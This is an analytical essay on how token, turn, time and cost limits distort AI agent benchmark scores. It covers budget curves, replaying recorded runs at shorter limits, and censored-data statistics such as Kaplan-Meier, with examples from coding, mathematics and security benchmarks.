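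### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's general argument rests on a relationship between two quantities: the time a skilled human needs for a task, and the fewest tokens with which any observed agent has solved it. AISI compared them for 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship is approximately a power law,

tokens needed = *a* × (human time)^*b*

where *a* is a constant and the fitted exponent *b* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If *b* is 1, a task that takes a human ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If *b* is 0.7, it needs about five times as many.

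Suppose a one-hour task needs at least a million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million then rules out every task longer than about 2.5 hours if *b* is 1, or 3.7 hours if *b* is 0.7. A 20-hour task would need 20 million or 8 million tokens respectively, so an agent would fail it however capable it was. The limit therefore removes successes only on the longest tasks, which usually matter most in judging whether a model is dangerous.

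The relationship could also explain why success rates rise smoothly as budgets grow, because each increase brings slightly longer tasks within reach.

The exponent is uncertain. The data include only tasks that some agent solved within its budget, so a long task that needs 500 million tokens is missing, and such gaps would make the relationship look flatter than it is. AISI also illustrates the relationship with a one-minute task that takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task that takes millions and a week-long task that takes billions. Taken literally, the hour-long task needs at least a hundred times as many tokens as the one-minute task but is only 60 times as long, which implies an exponent above 1.1.

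A more serious difficulty is that the minimum budget a task needs falls as models improve. AISI has six hacking tasks that it estimates would take a human more than eight hours. With only 2.5 million tokens per run, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. For these models, a budget that should have been too small for the longest tasks was enough for almost all of them. The same limit can thus hide a great deal about one generation of models and very little about the next, until evaluators find longer tasks, such as The Last Ones.

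### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond hacking. They ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations). They also used existing runs from The Last Ones and from 71 shorter hacking tasks, with budgets of 100 million and 50 million tokens.

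In the five main benchmarks, an agent could keep working after submitting an answer, with a limit of 999 submissions. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task under two conditions. In one, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct (or, for HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition, for a total of 23,880 runs.

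A second language model compared consecutive submissions and ended the run if at least three in a row were equivalent, which stopped agents from repeating the same submission indefinitely. The software also summarised the history whenever it exceeded 130,000 tokens. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the typical budget in published evaluations and the budget in this study. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the largest.

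| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

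The two large gains are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report them as 11.9 ± 10.4 and 11.7 ± 11.0 points, and because FrontierMath has 12 problems, each one is worth 8.3 points. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and an agent has few ways to do that in a medical conversation.

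In the shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In The Last Ones, three of the five models were still making progress at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one.

AISI's claim that newer models gain more from a large budget holds for some of these benchmarks. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the shorter hacking tasks, the scores of newer models rose clearly faster as the budget grew. On the other three benchmarks for which McFadyen and colleagues calculated this, release date made little difference.

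### Where the limit sits on the curve

AISI also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. This seems to conflict with the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points, but the results can both be true because they cover different ranges of token budgets.

AISI's 25% gain came from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, which is 3.3 doublings. The Terminal-Bench comparison, from 7.3 million to 10 million, covers less than half a doubling. Assuming every doubling adds the same number of points, that increase would add 3.4 points if AISI's 25% means percentage points, and a little under 2 if it means a relative increase. The measured gain of 1.3 points is therefore small mainly because the increase in budget was small. The SWE-Bench Pro comparison, from 16 million to 30 million tokens, covers almost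 a full doubling, which would add between 3.5 and 7 points under the same assumption. The measured gain was 0.3, which shows that performance had levelled off.

The way the runs ended fits this explanation. Without feedback, 34.5% of the Terminal-Bench runs used up their 10 million tokens, but only 7.9% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs used up their 30 million.

But most evaluators don't use the largest published budgets. Limits for SWE-Bench Pro range from 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to 473,000 and 16 million tokens, so five times as many turns allow about 34 times as many tokens. A 250-turn limit loses almost nothing, but a 50-turn limit ends runs before they reach the range where AISI found the 25% improvement. Gao and Peng's limits, for a different set of tasks, are 45 to 66 turns, much closer to 50 than to 250.

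Terminal-Bench sets a separate time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit, but half of the tasks allow 15 minutes or less, so the benchmark's own limit probably hides more than 1.3 points for a typical task.

### Limits in minutes and dollars

Time and money limits can have equally large effects. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code of real open-source projects and asked them to find a security flaw, write an input that triggers it, and repair it. The normal limits were 90 minutes and $10 per task. The table shows the percentage of 615 tasks that agents had completed at three time points. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from runs without the $10 limit, which had stopped more than half of its original runs.

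| Model | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.3 | 15.3 | 20.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that additional time brings diminishing returns. That is true of three of the models, but Opus 4.5 gained more in the last half hour (10.9 points) than in the half hour before (9.3), so its eventual solve rate could be much higher than 34%. Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving after an hour, and doubling its budget from $5 to $10 added only 0.2 points.

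In a later test with Opus 4.6 on 920 tasks, the effect of the budget limit depended heavily on what the agent had to do. Removing the $10 limit raised its success rate on the full task from 37.9% to 62.6%. When the agent already had an input that triggered the flaw and only needed to write the repair, removing the limit raised the rate only from 84.1% to 85.8%. The agent evidently spent its budget on finding the flaw.

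*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents write new tasks for training another model. A task was useful only if it posed a new problem, tested weaknesses the other model had shown before, and was solved by that model in one to four of six attempts. With 45 minutes per task, Kimi K3 scored 0.184 out of 1, the best result of five agents. With 180 minutes, it scored 0.541. Agents can reliably get the difficulty right only by letting the other model attempt a task and then adjusting it, and 45 minutes often left too little time for that.

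The size of this gain is uncertain because Luo and colleagues also set the model to reason as hard as possible in the longer runs, so they claim only that more time helps. Each usable task cost about the same under both limits, $11.88 with the short one and $12.62 with the long one. By the same figures, about 19% of short runs and 60% of long runs produced something usable. If repeated attempts were independent, four short runs would produce at least one usable task about 56% of the time. The longer limit may therefore have helped mainly by giving the agent more tries, rather than by letting it write tasks it could never have written in 45 minutes.

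### Agents that gain little from more tokens

Some agents keep reaching the limit without being close to success. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government bodies from nine participants, including the UK, Japan and the European Commission. AISI led the part on hacking, which tested two unnamed models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode.

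On Cybench, the harder benchmark, doubling Model E's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate, even though it had used up the smaller budget in about 81% of its failed runs. Gains had already begun to diminish before 1 million tokens. Model F reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs because it usually stopped working on the task long before then.

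Repetition in the transcripts may explain why the extra tokens did so little, since a run stuck in a loop can reach any limit. In 28.9% of its runs, Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. In 55.3%, it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one turn to the next. In one run, it wrote that it was giving up because the system wasn't responding, failed to end the run, and wrote that it was giving up again in the next turn.

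Model E solved only about a tenth of its Cybench runs and ran out of tokens in most of the others, so the share of runs cut off (*c*) was roughly 70%. The share of those runs that would have succeeded with twice the budget (*s*) was almost zero, so the loss, *c* × *s*, was also close to zero.

Seah and colleagues' result doesn't refute AISI's argument, which is mainly about recent models. AISI says that until late 2025 extra budget rarely helped, because agents lost track of their work and couldn't recover from mistakes. One doubling is also a much weaker test than the twentyfold increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. But the result does show that an agent stopped by a limit would not necessarily have done better with a larger budget.

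### Search with a checker

Another objection is that McFadyen and colleagues let their agents try again after a wrong submission. A wrong submission would normally end the run, and many runs would have stopped there, so the curves don't show the eventual solve rate.

On SWE-Bench Pro, permission to resubmit mattered far more than the token limit. The share of solved runs rose by 14.4 points between the first submission and the last useful one, while tokens beyond the largest published budget added only 0.3 points.

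Resubmission helps more when the agent gets feedback, because an agent that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. A person who asks a specialist question that nobody has the answer to could not provide that feedback.

Even the condition without feedback relies on a checker to some extent, because McFadyen and colleagues count a run as solved if any of its answers was right. A user who received five different answers would still have to choose one. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, but that can be true only of the last answer, since first answers did 12.7 points worse there.

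The objection does not explain all of the gain on FrontierMath. Without feedback, the larger budget added 11.4 points, almost the same as with it. Resubmission added 5.3 points over the whole run. Even if all of those successes came after the first million tokens, at least 6 of the 11.4 points must have come from runs in which the first answer was correct but arrived late. A limit of 1 million tokens would have hidden those successes in an ordinary evaluation too. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same calculation can't show that any of the gain came from late first answers, because resubmission added more points than the larger budget did.

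Splitting the budget among several runs gives further evidence that some problems need one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten shorter runs that together had the same number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs did better once the total reached about 219,000 tokens, and finished at 61% against 42%. On FrontierMath, they caught up only at 9 to 10 million tokens, and on SWE-Bench Pro at 23 to 30 million. Below those totals, each short run had too few tokens to make useful progress.

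How much the objection matters depends on whether the real task provides a way to check success. AISI's hacking tasks told agents only whether they had completed the task, which is fairly realistic because a hacker finds out at once whether a stolen password works. A programmer can run a project's existing tests, but those may not cover the bug that needs fixing.

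## The view that every score belongs to its budget

On this view, a score under a turn limit is accurate for anyone who will give the agent the same budget, and most users have a budget. The score misleads only when someone quotes it without the limit or mistakes it for the solve rate the agent would eventually reach without a limit. In *CodeClash*, for instance, the turn limit on each round is one of the rules of the tournament, like the clock in chess.

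In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) make this case for computer security agents. They argue that tests with very large budgets show what an attacker might achieve, but a team defending a company's network pays for every model call and lookup, so it needs to know how much an agent can do for a given sum.

Papers often publish scores without stating the budget. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) rates the AgentBench paper as the most open of the agent benchmark papers it covers. The AgentBench paper gives the maximum number of turns (8 to 35, depending on the task) and the approximate number of model calls, but not the number of tokens or the cost in dollars.

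Even when a paper fully states its limit, its score is only one point on the curve of score against budget. *DetourBench* (2026) allows agents up to 1.5 times the minimum number of actions a task requires, and 95 of the 99 failed runs ran out of actions. The paper didn't test other limits, so it is unknown whether most of those 95 runs would have succeeded with twice the minimum, or hardly any.

### Budget curves

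The proposed remedy is a budget curve, which gives the solve rate at every budget up to the largest one tested. Let *t* be the turn at which a run submits a correct patch. The solve rate at a budget of *B* turns is then

*S*(*B*) = (number of runs with *t* ≤ *B*) / (number of all runs)

For the ten invented runs described earlier, *S* reaches 10% at turn 14, 20% at turn 22, 30% at turn 30 and 40% at turn 41, then stays at 40% until the data end at turn 50. McFadyen and colleagues build their curves in much the same way, counting each run as zero until it first reaches its score.

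Gao and Peng's relabelled baseline provides four points on such a curve. An evaluator who reported only Claude 4 Sonnet's 46% at 52 turns would have been right, but readers could not easily have guessed that a limit eight turns lower would cut the score almost in half, to 24%.

A budget curve also shows how large a budget an agent needs to reach a chosen solve rate. *FC-SWE* (2026), which presents a method for training coding agents, allowed up to 11 attempts at each of 500 tasks. The original model needed about 8.2 million tokens per task to solve half the tasks, and the model trained with the new method needed about 3.2 million. To solve 60%, they needed 13.6 million and 5.1 million, respectively.

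Plots of success against tokens used or money spent can look like plots of score against budget, but they measure something different. *BeyondSWE* (2026) compares success with the tokens agents used, and finds that success levels off or falls at high token counts. Agents tend to run longest on the tasks they find hardest, so this pattern doesn't mean that a larger budget lowers the solve rate. Claude 4 Sonnet's longest runs succeeded much less often than its shortest ones, yet its solve rate rose with every increase in the limit. Princeton's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini* plots accuracy against cost with one point per agent. It shows which agents are good value, but not how accurate any of them would have been with half the money.

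### Anytime algorithms

Computer scientists described programs in this way long before there were coding agents. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang and colleagues trace the idea to Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy's 1988 work on planning under time pressure. An anytime algorithm has a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it, and the answer should improve the longer it runs. Its performance profile is the quality of the answer as a function of time. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance, and may have no usable answer if someone interrupts it early.

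If the evaluator accepts whatever changes are in the files when a coding agent reaches its limit, the agent works as an anytime algorithm whose answer is its current patch. An agent that sees a countdown is closer to a contract algorithm, because it can plan for the deadline. This difference determines whether one recorded run can substitute for many shorter ones.

### Replay

Suppose an agent works under a limit of 250 turns that it isn't told about, and the evaluator keeps a full record. The evaluator can find out what a limit of 64 would have produced without running the agent again. The agent would have received the same inputs for the first 64 turns under either limit, so the record already contains the shorter run. Reading shorter runs off a longer one is called replay, and it gives the whole budget curve from runs at the largest limit alone.

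Yang and colleagues give conditions under which replay is exact, meaning that the submitted patch and the cost have the same probability distribution as they would if the stopping rule had operated during the run. The rule may use only what has happened so far. It may end the run and choose which existing patch to submit, but it must not change anything the agent sees or works on before then. The record must also contain everything that the rule and the scoring depend on. A silent turn limit meets these conditions because it depends only on the number of turns taken. A rule that stops every run that is going to fail breaks the first condition because it depends on what happens later.

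Replay also needs far fewer tasks than independent runs. Yang and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point change from one of their stopping rules takes 56 tasks with replay and 1,184 with independent runs.

Reminders break the condition because they change what the agent reads from the first turn. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Gemini 3 Flash had a budget of 50 tool calls and solved 55.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it could see how much was left, 18.6 points more than when it couldn't. Replaying runs made without the display would have missed that gain. *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026) replays shorter time limits for simulated robots and warns that its curves describe the recorded actions, not what the robots would have done if told of a different budget. For a deployment with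 a countdown, each point on the curve requires new runs.

Limits on money, tokens or time cause a smaller discrepancy, because an agent can overshoot them. The software in *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, checks the budget only between calls, so one long call can go well past it. A replay that cuts the run off exactly at the limit is therefore slightly stricter than the live test.

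### Early step-limit curves

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) used replay in *SWE-smith* to estimate how many tasks a model would solve under different step limits. They had trained the model, the fairly small SWE-agent-LM-32B, on 5,016 successful runs by stronger models. They took a single set of its runs with a limit of 75 steps and assumed that a success ending at step *n* would have been a failure under any limit below *n*.

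The resulting chart puts the small model ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at very low limits, although Claude solves 58.2% of SWE-bench Verified overall and the small model solves 40.2%. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that the assumption is a little too harsh, because the agent software submits whatever changes exist when it stops a run, and some of those changes solve the task.

SWE-bench (2025) published similar charts for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in August. Its leaderboard for simple agents gives every model $3 and 250 steps per task. GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, while Sonnet 4 levelled off only at about 100. The charts also count unsubmitted work as unsolved, which SWE-bench calls a slight simplification because an agent may keep testing after its last edit.

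The team summed up the pattern as "agents succeed fast, but fail slowly". A later post on the SWE-bench blog explains that agents spend most of their money on tasks they can't solve, so their average cost depends heavily on the limit. A published cost per task therefore applies only to the budget it was measured under, just as a solve rate does.

### What is in the files at the cut-off

A curve based on submissions doesn't show whether an agent already had a correct patch when the evaluator stopped it. To find out, Yang and colleagues studied about 6,000 runs by eight open models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The runs used two kinds of agent software, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. For each run, they restored the project to its original state, executed the recorded commands in order without calling the model, and saved the patch after every command. (For newer runs, they saved the patches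 while the agent was working.) They then tested the patches with the benchmark's hidden tests. This shows when a patch became correct, how much the run had cost by then, and whether a later edit broke the patch.

As a check, they compared the last reconstructed patch in each run with the one in the original record. The two matched in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, and they excluded the other three. This is good evidence that the method works, though it doesn't prove that every earlier patch was reconstructed correctly.

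Yang and colleagues used these records to test Gao and Peng's 75th-percentile cut-off on five sets of runs by Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. The limit saved 13% to 21% of the cost but lowered the solve rate by 8 to 16 percentage points if stopped runs scored zero. Gao and Peng's relabelled baseline gave losses of 8 to 12 points, so their result for a silent limit also holds for a newer model with different agent software. About a quarter of the runs were cut off, so a loss of 8 to 16 points means roughly a third to two thirds of those runs would have succeeded.

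If the evaluator submitted the current patch instead, the limit saved just as much but lowered the score by at most 4.3 points. The scoring rule therefore accounted for nearly half or more of the loss in every set. The agent had often finished the repair and was still checking it. After its tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands, and in mini-SWE-agent it then submitted the same patch in 80% to 87% of cases.

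This also explains why a turn limit is a crude way to save money. On the same runs, submitting the patch the first time the project's own tests passed saved 26% to 31%, and waiting until they had passed twice on the same patch saved 18% to 23%. Scores under both rules stayed within 3 points of those from the full runs.

All of these savings and losses rest on an older scoring convention that Yang and colleagues later found faulty. It ignored changes that an agent had already staged in Git (marked for the next commit), so a finished patch could look empty. Correcting this raised some models' solve rates by up to 7 points. It also made early stopping look worse, with the loss from stopping at the first passing test growing from 3.0 to 3.9 points on one set of new tasks. Yang and colleagues did not recalculate the results for the turn limit, so its true losses may be somewhat larger than the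 published ones.

### When further work lowers the score

A turn limit the agent isn't told about can increase the number of successes only if the evaluator grades the patch as it stands when a run is stopped, rather than scoring every stopped run zero. An agent may have a correct patch at turn 50 and ruin it by turn 80, in which case a 50-turn limit would turn a failure into a success.

Yang and colleagues express the effect of stopping early as

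change in solve rate = −*r* × *u* × *δ*

where *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops and *u* is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its patch. The last factor, *δ*, is the net repair per change: the share of changed patches that go from wrong to correct, minus the share that go from correct to wrong. The formula has the same form as the earlier loss formula, *c* × *s*, with *u* × *δ* in place of *s*.

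For example, one of their rules stops a run when the same patch has passed the project's tests twice. With Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, the rule stopped 88% of runs. The agent would have changed its patch in 40% of those, with a net repair of 0.08, so the rule lowered the score by 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or about 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model would have changed its patch in only 10% of stopped runs, and the rule lowered the score by 0.3 points.

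With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *δ* was −0.20 for stopping when tests first passed and −0.18 for stopping when they had passed twice. Its later edits broke more patches than they repaired. Stopping at the first pass raised the solve rate by 1.7 points and cut costs by 19.0%, while stopping after two passes raised it by 0.9 points and cut costs by 13.5%. These figures use the corrected scoring; under the older convention, the solve rate gains were 3.0 and 1.7 points.

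The larger gain is about four of 229 runs, which could easily be luck, and Yang and colleagues do not present it as an established improvement. Both rules also stop a run only after a test passes. A turn limit would help in the same way only if it happened to end the run after the correct patch and before the harmful edit.

A similar hint comes from outside programming. *SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in 3D scenes, scores the state of an agent's work under limits from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points over that range, but on one type of task the change ranged from a gain of 6.1 points to a loss of 3.0. A score measured under a limit therefore doesn't always understate what an agent would achieve with more time, and does so reliably only when the evaluator ignores unsubmitted work.

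### Security agents at fixed cost

Kassianik and colleagues applied replay to spending limits. They tested agents on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, and on BOTS v1, a set of 31 questions that require the agent to investigate an attack using a company's logs. Each agent attempted every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The agents didn't know how much they could spend, so the researchers could replay the attempts with a lower limit without changing the agents' behavior.

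The table compares scores under a replayed limit of $0.80 with scores from the full runs. Cybench scores are success rates, and BOTS v1 scores are percentages of the available points.

| Model | Cybench, $0.80 | Cybench, full run | BOTS v1, $0.80 | BOTS v1, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 94.0 | 74.1 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6 | 74.4 | 91.3 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1 | 86.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
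| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9 | 43.9 | 73.8 | 77.8 |

How much a larger budget helped depended on both the model and the task. Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points on hacking but only 2.6 on investigation, whereas GPT-5.5 gained 2.6 on hacking and 6.9 on investigation. Even for the same model, a curve measured on one kind of task is a poor predictor of the curve on another.

A buyer can calculate the cost of additional successes from results at two limits, but not from a result at one. For DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench, 117 attempts at the lower limit cost $30.43 and produced 89 successes, or $0.34 per success. The higher limit cost another $18.45 and added 12 successes, or about $1.54 per additional success. A buyer who values a solved challenge at $1 should therefore choose the lower limit, even though the average cost per success at the higher limit is only $0.48.

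Kassianik and colleagues recorded DeepSeek v4 Pro's hacking runs on Cybench under a limit of $0.75, so replaying them at $0.80 could only reproduce the original score. They warn against taking the unchanged score as evidence that extra money doesn't help the model. The average attempt cost about $0.57, so many had probably come close to the limit. On BOTS v1, where the same model had up to $2.10, it gained 4 points from the budget above $0.80.

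Raising the budget from $2.10 to $4.20 per attempt improved DeepSeek v4 Flash's score on BOTS v1 by only 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +6.9. But the agents also had a limit of 250 messages, which 8 of 93 attempts reached with $2.10 and 14 reached with $4.20. More money could not help those attempts. A curve of score against one kind of budget holds only for the other limits in force when the scores were measured.

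### Where the curve ends

Replay can shorten a run but not lengthen it, so a budget curve ends at the largest budget anyone has tested. A curve that is flat at its end may rise at larger budgets, as it does for The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, where even the strongest models complete no attacks within 30 million tokens.

The fact that users have budgets too doesn't always support this view. Someone who releases a model for anyone to download doesn't know how much its future users will spend. A user who sees an agent making progress can also decide to pay for more turns, which a fixed limit in an evaluation doesn't allow.

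Even generous limits can leave many runs unfinished. Yang and colleagues allowed 250 steps, about four times the 75th-percentile limit for Claude 4 Sonnet in Gao and Peng's experiment, yet half of GLM-4.7-Flash's runs were still unfinished at that point. The curve shows the model's solve rate at 250 steps, but not how many of the unfinished runs would have ended in a correct patch.

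## The view that cut-off runs are censored data

On this view, an evaluator should analyse stopped runs with statistical methods for censored data instead of scoring them as failures. Those methods are useful when runs stop at different points for reasons unrelated to their progress. But most coding evaluations give every run the same limit, in which case applying the methods correctly gives only the share of runs that solved their task by that limit.

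### Earlier work on stopped programs

Computer scientists encountered this problem more than thirty years ago. *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL* (Segre, Elkan and Russell, 1991) examined tests of explanation-based learning (EBL), in which a problem-solving program extracts shortcuts from its past solutions. Looking through the shortcuts takes time, so learning can slow the program down on easy problems and still speed it up on hard ones. Researchers typically set a time limit per problem and added up the time each program used, counting the full limit for any problem it didn't solve.

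An invented example with five problems shows how the choice of limit can reverse the verdict.

| Limit per problem | Total time without learning | Total time with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.50 s | 2.98 s |
| 1.5 seconds | 3.00 s | 3.48 s |
| 3 seconds | 4.50 s | 3.61 s |
| long enough to solve everything | 7.50 s | 3.61 s |

With a limit of 1 second, the learning program appears to take 19% more time than the program without learning, and a second experiment at 1.5 seconds seems to confirm this. At 3 seconds, the learning program is about 20% faster. When both programs have time to solve everything, the learning program needs less than half as much time as the other.

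Leaving out the unsolved problems makes the comparison worse. If Segre and colleagues count only the problems that both programs solved, learning looks 62% slower with the 1-second limit and 69% slower with the 3-second limit. The result hardly changes with the limit, but it is wrong because it excludes the hardest problem, on which learning saves the most time.

Etzioni and Etzioni (1994), in *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments*, recognised these data as censored but did not adopt the medical methods unchanged. The standard tests for paired data discard any problem that neither program solved, which assumes that the programs' relative performance is the same on those problems as on the others.

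Their own tests assume the worst case for the program believed to be faster. The simpler test counts how often that program finishes first, and treats every problem that neither program finished as a loss for it. If that program still wins significantly often, the evidence would be at least as strong without any limit.

This guarantee makes the tests conservative. On roughly 100 scheduling problems, one program took 685 seconds with learned rules and 4,391 without them. The simple test found no significant difference, because the rules helped on 48 problems and hurt on 41. A second test, which also ranks the differences by size, found a significant difference. Etzioni and Etzioni calculated that this second test can't reach significance at the 1% level once the supposedly faster program leaves about 20% of problems unfinished. A silent limit at the 75th percentile exceeds that threshold,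 since it leaves 25% unfinished.

The guarantee also covers only comparisons of speed, where the program that finishes first wins regardless of what the other would have done later. With coding agents, the question is often whether the other agent would have solved the task at all, and a run stopped at the limit doesn't show that.

Cohen and Kim (1993), in *A Bootstrap Test for Comparing Performance of Programs When Data Are Censored*, gave up the guarantee to get a more sensitive test. Their test compares the average times of the trials that finished, and estimates by repeated resampling how large a difference chance would produce. In one of their invented examples, robot A beats robot B in eight of ten trials and runs out of time once, while B runs out of time in three. The average times of the finished trials leave out the trials in which B did worst, and are almost identical, at 341 and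 349.

Later work concentrated on SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a logical formula or prove that there is none. Some formulas take a solver a fraction of a second and others take days, so researchers nearly always set a time limit. *SATzilla* (2011) describes a system that chooses between solvers by predicting how long each will need for a formula. When a run is cut off, the system treats the time it reached as a lower bound on the true time, replaces it with a predicted time, and refits the prediction model. *Run2Survive* (2020) uses survival analysis to choose between algorithms, and criticises the common habits of discarding timed-out runs or filling in a default time.

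*SATzilla* credits the first use of censored runs in this field to Matteo Gagliolo and Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *Impact of censored sampling on the performance of restart strategies* (2006), they started 1,000 runs of a solver side by side, 20 on each of 50 problems, and stopped the rest once a chosen share had finished. They used these data to work out how long to let a solver run before restarting it with a different random seed. The restart rule performed well until they stopped 80% or more of the runs. But their estimate of the full distribution of running times deteriorated quickly as they stopped more runs, especially beyond the point where they stopped observing.

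These findings don't conflict, because the restart rule depends mainly on how many runs finish early. Similarly, runs that stop at 64 turns can be excellent data for choosing between budgets of 40 and 50 turns, but an evaluator can learn very little from them about turn 100.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

The estimator Kaplan and Meier published in 1958 uses the fact that a run can be unsolved after turn 40 only if it was unsolved after every earlier turn. For each turn, it calculates the chance that a run still unsolved before that turn stays unsolved through it, then multiplies these chances.

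Let *t*₁, *t*₂, … be the turns, in order, at which at least one run solves its task. Let *nᵢ* be the number of runs still going just before turn *tᵢ*, and *dᵢ* the number that solve their task at that turn. The estimated hazard is *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*, so the chance that a run passes turn *tᵢ* unsolved, if it has come that far, is 1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*. The estimated share of runs still unsolved after turn *t* is

*U*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

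with one factor for every *tᵢ* up to and including *t*. The estimated share solved is 1 − *U*(*t*).

A censored run counts in every *nᵢ* until it stops and in none after that, so it contributes only what the evaluator saw. Wang and colleagues point out that the number at risk therefore falls when runs are censored as well as when events occur.

Suppose that 20 of 100 runs solve their tasks by turn 20. A server failure then ends 40 of the other 80. Of the 40 that continue, 10 solve their tasks by turn 40. Counting the lost runs as failures gives a solve rate of 30%, and dropping them gives 30 out of 60, or 50%. Kaplan-Meier gives

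1 − (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 10/40) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 40%

This is the right answer if the server failure struck at random. The 40 lost runs would then have produced about 10 solutions, as the 40 that continued did, for a total of 40 out of 100. Dropping the lost runs gives too high a figure because none of them had finished in the first 20 turns, so they were slower than average.

This calculation assumes independent censoring, which means that at any turn, the runs the evaluator stops observing have the same prospects as those that continue.

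Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, met this condition by design. They ran a SAT solver on 265,000 variants of 53 formulas. A few variants took more than ten days, so they gave each run a limit of 5,000 seconds plus a random extra time averaging 12 hours. Some runs therefore continued long after others had been cut off, and because the limits were random, the continuing runs were a fair sample. Kaplan-Meier could use them to estimate what the runs cut off earlier would have done. The study also avoided a complication that coding agents create, because a SAT solver doesn't return a wrong answer and stop.

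### Treating a wrong submission as censored

Suppose an evaluator runs Claude 4 Sonnet under a silent limit of 64 turns. According to the counts from Gao and Peng's unlimited baseline, 75 of 100 runs would submit a patch in time, and 63 of those patches would be correct. The agent's eventual solve rate was 75%. Dropping the 25 stopped runs gives a solve rate of 63 out of 75, or 84%, which is nine points too high. Counting them as failures gives 63%, which is twelve points too low.

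It is a mistake to try to improve the estimate by using Kaplan-Meier with solving as the event and everything else that ends a run, including a wrong submission, as censoring. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) reports that medical researchers often do the same with patients who die of something other than the disease under study. The table shows the effect on Claude's results.

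| Turns | Runs at start | Solved | Wrong patch | Factor | Kaplan-Meier estimate of share solved | Actual share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–44 | 100 | 24 | 3 | 76/100 | 24.0% | 24% |
| 45–52 | 73 | 22 | 3 | 51/73 | 46.9% | 46% |
| 53–64 | 48 | 17 | 6 | 31/48 | 65.7% | 63% |
| 65 and over | 25 | 12 | 13 | 13/25 | 82.2% | 75% |

By turn 64, the estimate is about 66%, slightly above the 63% of runs that had succeeded. By the end it is 82%, although only 75 of the 100 runs succeeded. No run in this baseline had a turn limit and every run finished, so the extra seven points come entirely from treating agents that made wrong submissions as if they might still have solved their tasks.

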